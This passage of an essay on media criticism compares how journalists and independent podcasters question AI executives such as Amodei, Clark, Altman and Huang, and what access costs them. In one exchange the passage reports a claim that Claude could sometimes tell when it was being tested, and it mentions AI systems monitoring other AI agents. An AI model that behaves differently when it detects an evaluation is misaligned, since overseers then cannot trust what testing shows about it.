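A host who can't or won't challenge a chief executive face to face can invite someone who disagrees with the executive. In October 2026 Klein interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who, with his colleague Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI is a "normal technology". The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) summarises their case as saying that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies for society to have a road map for dealing with it. Klein had mostly let Amodei's forecast stand in 2024. The Narayanan interview challenged its premise, but two and a half years later and without Amodei present.

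Newton and Roose let the two fired OpenAI researchers tell their side as early as the second episode of Machine Gods, which suggests that keeping Altman happy is not their main concern.

The obvious weakness of interviewing critics in separate episodes is that the chief executive never has to answer them. Narayanan can explain why he thinks Amodei is wrong, but only Amodei can say what he will do if Narayanan is right, and a listener who hears only one of the two episodes gets one side. The method works much better as preparation for interviewing the executive. A fired researcher can describe a particular decision inside OpenAI, and the host can ask Altman to respond to that account the next time he comes on. If the host never does, the critical guests have mostly served to make the show look balanced.

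### Did toughness cost anyone their access?

Karen Hao has said that OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after she published a critical profile of the company in MIT Technology Review in 2020. She still wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical book about the company. A reporter who loses access can talk to former employees and read documents, but an interview show needs the guest, so its hosts have more reason to be careful than Hao had.

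Roose and Newton's experience with Altman, however, suggests that journalists can keep their access after unflattering coverage. Roose embarrassed Microsoft in 2023 by publishing his conversation with its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Altman still joined him on stage in 2025, while the Times was suing OpenAI. Newton's dinner invitation came after he had written about how Altman behaved that night. Continued access after bad publicity is better evidence than repeat visits alone, which critics would expect soft hosts to get anyway. But none of this coverage did OpenAI the kind of damage that an investigation can do.

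Superhuman, the software company that owns Grammarly, had listed journalists, including Newton and Nilay Patel, editor in chief of The Verge, as experts in one of its features without their knowledge. The Verge reported this, and CJR says Patel had by chance already booked Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, for his podcast. Mehrotra kept the appointment, and CJR called the interview incisive. But Mehrotra also had an apology to explain, so he may have needed the interview more than Patel did.

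Levy's career suggests that this is what matters most. In 1984 he could phone Microsoft, say he was coming, and talk to Steve Ballmer and Bill Gates with no press officer in the room. Now even a four-person startup may want its PR firm to sit in. After he published his book on Facebook, the company told him that he had been fair but that no one would ever get such access again, and he hasn't interviewed Zuckerberg since.

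Microsoft treated Levy better. When he wrote about its revival, he asked for interviews about the allegations of anti-competitive behaviour that European and American regulators were investigating, and he included things the company wouldn't have chosen. Anthropic let him sit in on meetings and interview Amodei several times. Levy told CJR that AI companies "want their stories told" because they are involved in something frightening and it helps them to let a journalist in, up to a point. He said he also talks to critics, but he doesn't go into a company to trash it, and if he gets access he lets the company tell its story.

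If Levy is right, journalists risk little by being tough while a company still needs the press to explain it, and more once it doesn't. Anthropic has since gone public and is now one of the largest companies in the world, so his experience there may already be out of date. OpenAI has become more combative without cutting off every journalist. Tani cites a media observer who contrasted Altman's reflective interview with Klein in 2021 with his Hard Fork appearance in 2025, and the complaint to NBC shows that a company can make trouble for a journalist and still give interviews.

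Some journalists think fairness protects access. Chris Whipple, who writes about White House chiefs of staff, told CJR that Donald Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spoke to him because she had read his earlier work and expected him to treat her fairly. When Roose left the Times, he quoted similar advice from an older colleague, that accuracy wins more respect from the people you write about than cheerleading does. It's good advice, but accounts of how to keep access naturally come from people who still have it.

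### Why an unasked question is hard to spot

Readers of a transcript can criticise a soft question, but they can't see the questions a host decided not to ask. Newton ran out of time to ask Altman how he had changed as a leader, and this is known only because Newton wrote about it. Other questions may be missing because the host didn't know enough to ask them, the host and guest had agreed to avoid the subject, or an editor cut a dull answer. Even the host may not be sure of the reason.

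Refusals are just as hard to see. Margaret Brennan, who moderates Face the Nation on CBS, told CJR that people ask her why she didn't have someone on, even though she may have invited them. Outsiders can't tell whether a chief executive turned down a tough host or was never invited.

Outsiders can check whether the material for a question was public before the interview. Google's documents were available to 60 Minutes, and the lawsuits against OpenAI were public knowledge before Khalaf's lunch interview. This shows that an interviewer missed a chance, but not that they did so to protect their access. To judge the motive, it would help to compare the questions a host asks Altman with those the host asks someone of similar importance whom he has no hope of interviewing again. The questions the host wrote down beforehand and didn't use would help even more, but podcasts almost never publish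 them.

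## The case for independent hosts, and how the two compare

The best argument for independent hosts is that some of them know the subject better than most journalists. A host who uses AI coding tools every week can tell when an answer about them is weak. Independent hosts can also record for as long as they like, which gives them time to return to a question. Guests may also say more to a host who doesn't seem to be after a headline.

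All of this helped Dwarkesh Patel when he interviewed Dario Amodei in February 2026. In Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that AI is "almost there for software engineering", and Patel asks, "By what metric?" Patel points out that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity, because compilers, which turn code into machine instructions, already write "all the lines" in a sense. Amodei agrees, and when Patel asks where all the new software is, he replies that adoption takes time.

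Patel later returned to this, citing a study from the previous year. Experienced developers had felt more productive with AI tools but, by his account, were about 20 per cent less productive. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous and that the company had "zero time for bullshit". Patel replied that the developers in the study had felt the same way, and asked why the leading labs kept overtaking each other if the gains were so large. Amodei finally estimated that coding models were producing an overall speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent six months earlier.

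In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that offering such a small figure was against Amodei's interests, and that he doesn't believe the figure was that small. Patel probably wouldn't have got any figure if he had accepted the first answer, and he needed to know the research to see what was wrong with the second.

He also used the length of the interview well. He asked when an AI would be able to learn his video editors' job as well as a person does in six months. Amodei talked about computer use, coding and the amount of text a model can take in at once. About 15 minutes later Patel asked again, this time for a specific year. Amodei guessed one to three years, with roughly even odds, and was at least 95 per cent sure it would happen within ten.

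Patel gently asked Amodei what future historians would miss, and the reply was the most worrying thing Amodei said. He feared that somebody would walk into his office with a half-page memo and give him two minutes to choose between A and B, that he would pick B because he had to eat lunch, and that this would turn out to be the most consequential decision of all. Klein had pressed him in 2024 about private companies holding so much power, and here Amodei described how carelessly a leader might use it. Patel could have asked which decisions Anthropic had already made that way, but he moved on to how Amodei finds time to write long essays.

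Patel doesn't work for a publisher, but he has sponsors. One of the three on this episode, Labelbox, sells AI developers the tasks and simulated environments in which models learn by trial and reward. The sponsorship didn't stop Patel from asking Amodei why labs were building so many of these environments if models would soon learn on the job.

### The objection from Lex Fridman

Lex Fridman has the same advantages but uses them very differently. He has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering and a research post at MIT. He often talks to guests for three hours, and they have included Altman, Zuckerberg and Hassabis. In CJR's *The Idiot* (2025), Maddy Crowell writes that he is never confrontational and hardly ever challenges a falsehood. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told him that the CIA was the biggest funder of journalism in the world, Fridman nodded along.

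He did object when Donald Trump called Kamala Harris a communist, saying that many listeners would disagree. Trump said she was a Marxist, and Fridman replied that her father was the Marxist. The New Yorker later found that this was false too, and a better-prepared host wouldn't have said it.

Most of the unchallenged claims Crowell cites were made by politicians, and an engineering background doesn't help a host much in challenging those. The examples show what can happen when a host has plenty of time and a relaxed guest but doesn't want an argument. They are weaker evidence about how Fridman questions AI executives.

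In 2019 Fridman was the lead author of a disputed study of Tesla's Autopilot, which claimed that people did not become distracted when using it. Elon Musk invited him to Tesla for an interview, which gave him access to the rest of Silicon Valley. Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts at the University of Wollongong, told CJR that Fridman's show is "glorified PR". She described a loop in which letting guests present themselves as they wish brings him more famous guests, who bring him more listeners. An independent host can depend on access as heavily as a journalist does, and has no editor to notice it.

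Bhaskar Sunkara, the president of The Nation and a past guest on the show, defended this style to Crowell. He thinks listeners learn a lot about people's worldviews by letting them talk at length on their own terms. Musk, for example, told Fridman that "my mind is a storm" and that most people wouldn't want to be him, which he might never have told a hostile interviewer. Listeners do learn something about Musk from this, but not what his companies will do.

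### Two interviews with Anthropic, eleven days apart

Klein and Patel each interviewed a founder of Anthropic within two weeks, so their interviews can be compared fairly closely. Fortune (2026) dates Patel's interview with Amodei to 13 February. The notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026) give 24 February as the release date of Klein's interview with Jack Clark, a co-founder who was then head of policy. Klein's interview lasted 98 minutes, so independents aren't the only hosts with time to return to a question. The notes also link to an interview with Amodei by another Times columnist, Ross Douthat, with a title about whether AI models are conscious.

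Roose and Newton reran Klein's episode on Hard Fork while they were on holiday in March, under the title *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026). They introduced Clark as "a great thinker and talker" and joked about how soothing his British accent was. Klein's questions were much tougher than their introduction.

Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code came up in both interviews. Amodei raised it with Patel, saying it had come true at Anthropic but was a weak test. He listed harder tests, ending with 90 per cent less demand for software engineers, "which I think will happen". Patel didn't ask what those engineers would do. He asked about productivity and, much later, how Anthropic should price a model that could fully replace a remote worker.

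When Klein asked whether the forecast had come true, Clark said that Claude wrote "comfortably the majority" of Anthropic's code. Klein did not press him on whether that meant 90 per cent, and instead turned to staffing, pointing out that Anthropic employed more software engineers than two years earlier. Clark agreed, but said the value of junior people had become "a bit more dubious". When Klein returned to this nearly twenty minutes later, Clark confirmed that Anthropic's hiring preferences were shifting. Asked to bet on graduate unemployment in three years' time, Clark said it would be higher, "but not by much".

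Anthropic's reluctance to let competitors use its coding tools also came up in both interviews. Amodei offered it to Patel as proof that the tools worked, while Klein used it to criticize the company. Klein said Anthropic had cut OpenAI off from Claude Code, apparently because the tool speeds up research. He added that everyone at these companies claims to want caution, but speed is almost their only advantage over each other. Clark said the public would want outside checks before AI systems improved themselves. Klein called this faith in regulation "a very naive deus ex machina", because Congress had passed nothing major on AI.

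Clark answered that he had co-written a paper in 2021 calling for governments to monitor AI, and that within two years official institutes were testing models. Klein replied that far more money was going into making the systems faster than into testing them. He added that Anthropic's own reports suggested Claude could sometimes tell when it was being tested.

Klein managed all this without Patel's technical knowledge. When Clark mentioned a command that deletes everything on a computer, Klein said he had "no idea what that means". But a moment later, after Clark said society would have to work out how to supervise code written by AI, Klein asked one of his best questions. He told Clark not to "pass the buck" and asked what Anthropic was doing. Clark described systems for monitoring agents, and when Klein asked whether this meant AI watching AI all the way down, he said, "Eventually, yes."

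Three of the tougher exchanges from each interview compare as follows. All six had a critical premise.

| Host and subject | Outside evidence | Follow-up | Checkable commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein: supervising code written by AI | None | Yes | None |
| Klein: whether Anthropic can slow down | The block on OpenAI; Anthropic's test reports | Yes | Loosely, to say more about its testing during 2026 |
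| Klein: graduate jobs | The poor record of retraining schemes, in general terms | Yes | Higher graduate unemployment in three years |
| Patel: gains from AI coding | A study of developers | Yes | A speed-up of 15 to 20 per cent, hard for outsiders to check |
| Patel: buying computing power | Mainly Amodei's own statements | Yes | Trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 |
| Patel: who writes Claude's principles | None | Briefly | None |

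In this small sample the hosts pressed about equally hard, but Patel got more numbers, partly because he was interviewing a chief executive, who can answer for spending and revenue. Klein was interviewing Clark, a head of policy, who is the right person to ask about unemployment insurance. Klein also spent much of his first half-hour having Clark explain agents to listeners who had never used one. Anthropic's leaders agreed to both interviews, so neither host was chosen at random.

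### What each host pressed

Patel pressed hardest on money. Amodei expected AI with the abilities of Nobel prize winners within a year or two, so Patel asked why Anthropic was buying less computing power than some competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic's annual revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Anthropic had to order data centres a year or two ahead, and if it planned for $1 trillion in revenue and took in $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

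Patel wasn't satisfied, because even Amodei's slowest timeline seemed to justify far more spending. He estimated from Amodei's industry figures that Anthropic might be spending about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Amodei wouldn't give exact figures for the company but said that "these numbers are too small". Fortune ran a news story on the exchange, and a business reporter would have been glad to ask Patel's question.

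Patel did less well on profit. He asked why Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028, just when it should want to reinvest everything, and suggested that it must be underinvesting. Amodei gave him a long lesson in economics, and Mowshowitz thought it was the first time in a long while that Patel "flat out was not prepared on a key issue". Still, Patel got a clear explanation when he said plainly that the three leading firms weren't making money and asked what would change. In Amodei's made-up example, a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next one.

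The two interviews only partly fit the expectation that journalists will concentrate on jobs, power and democratic control while Patel sticks to forecasts and finance. Klein kept returning to jobs. After years of conferences about AI and work, he asked Clark, "Do we have policy?" Clark admitted there were no clear ideas, only "generalized anxiety". When Clark suggested longer unemployment support and apprenticeships, Klein said he found this answer depressing. He later asked whether $10 billion or $15 billion in public prizes for solving social problems would change Anthropic's research priorities. Clark said he didn't think so, because public bodies struggle to use the technology.

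But Patel also asked about democratic control. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and Patel objected that the company's own staff write it and can change it at any time, even though it may guide systems that much of the economy depends on. Amodei suggested three sources of correction: Anthropic's own revisions, comparison with other companies' documents, and input from society. Patel said he really liked the idea of competition between companies' constitutions. He added that real constitutions change through a formal process, not with "the vibes", but he didn't turn this into a question, and Amodei never had to say who could overrule Anthropic.

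The two hosts pushed in opposite directions on regulation. Klein doubted that Anthropic would be restrained enough without strong rules. Patel worried that state laws would block the benefits of AI, and cited a Tennessee bill against training chatbots to give emotional support. Amodei called the bill "dumb" but defended Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Patel's questions were hard for Amodei, but they wouldn't have reassured a listener who thinks AI companies already have too much freedom.

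Mowshowitz complains that Patel and Amodei barely discussed alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Patel asked how the world could cope with many misaligned AIs at once, but not whether Anthropic could align its own. Klein asked Clark how confident he was that people would still understand these systems as they improved one another.

Klein got no answers about Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over whether the department could keep using the company's systems. Clark said he couldn't discuss an "extremely important partner", and Klein accepted this and asked about military AI in general. He could have asked which uses of Claude the company would refuse from any customer, since Clark could have answered that without describing the talks with the department.

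### Tyler Cowen and Altman

The comparison is looser for OpenAI. Cowen questioned Altman on stage at the Progress Conference in October 2025, four months after Hard Fork Live (Cowen 2025, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). He began by asking how Altman had become even more productive. He soon asked whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies, as it does nuclear power plants.

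Altman said that once something is big enough, the government is in effect its insurer of last resort. Cowen replied that he was worried about the government becoming the insurer of first resort, and added that it was already taking stakes in companies such as Intel. Altman said he didn't want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies, a statement people can quote back to him if OpenAI ever asks for that kind of help.

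Cowen's next topic shows what an economist can add. ChatGPT had found hotels for him and his wife in France and Spain, and OpenAI had earned nothing from it. Altman said that taking money to recommend a worse hotel would be catastrophic for users' trust, but a standard booking fee would probably be fine. Cowen said he was worried about the fee, not bribery. People could find a hotel with OpenAI's expensive model and book it through a cheaper agent, so OpenAI could charge no more than the cheapest agent. He asked how such fees would pay for smarter models. Altman conceded that the way to make money from the world's smartest model was "certainly not hotel booking", and said he would rather earn it from scientific discoveries.

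This put part of OpenAI's business plan in doubt without accusing Altman of anything. Cowen was much easier on him over advertising. Altman said he had "no idea" what an advertisement in ChatGPT would look like and left such things to a colleague. Cowen then asked for the best argument that AI was not a bubble, which invited Altman to make OpenAI's case. Cowen got one of his clearest answers when he simply asked whether scientific labs might have GPT-6 that year, and Altman said, "Not this year."

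### Patel and Jensen Huang

Patel's argument with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shows that independent hosts, like journalists, can confront guests over political questions. In their April 2026 interview, they spent more than 37 minutes on whether American companies should sell AI chips to China, according to the timestamps in Patel's *Jensen Huang*. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* says they argued "often quite heatedly". In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) treated the episode as a debate to be won and called it "really excellent".

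Two months earlier, Patel had taken the other side with Amodei, who supports controls on chip exports. He asked Amodei why China shouldn't have its own "country of geniuses in a data center" and argued that trade had made more than a billion Chinese people better off. He asked Huang, who wants to sell the chips, about the danger of selling them. News interviewers routinely take the side opposite their guest, and Patel seems to have learned to do so without their training.

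Patel's persistence didn't get an answer that satisfied everyone. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepts Huang's point that America gains if China relies on its technology. But he complains that whenever Patel asked whether the best chips would make China more dangerous now, Huang "just kept repeating his point". Patel had the time and knowledge to keep asking and was willing to annoy his guest, but Huang could still decline to engage.
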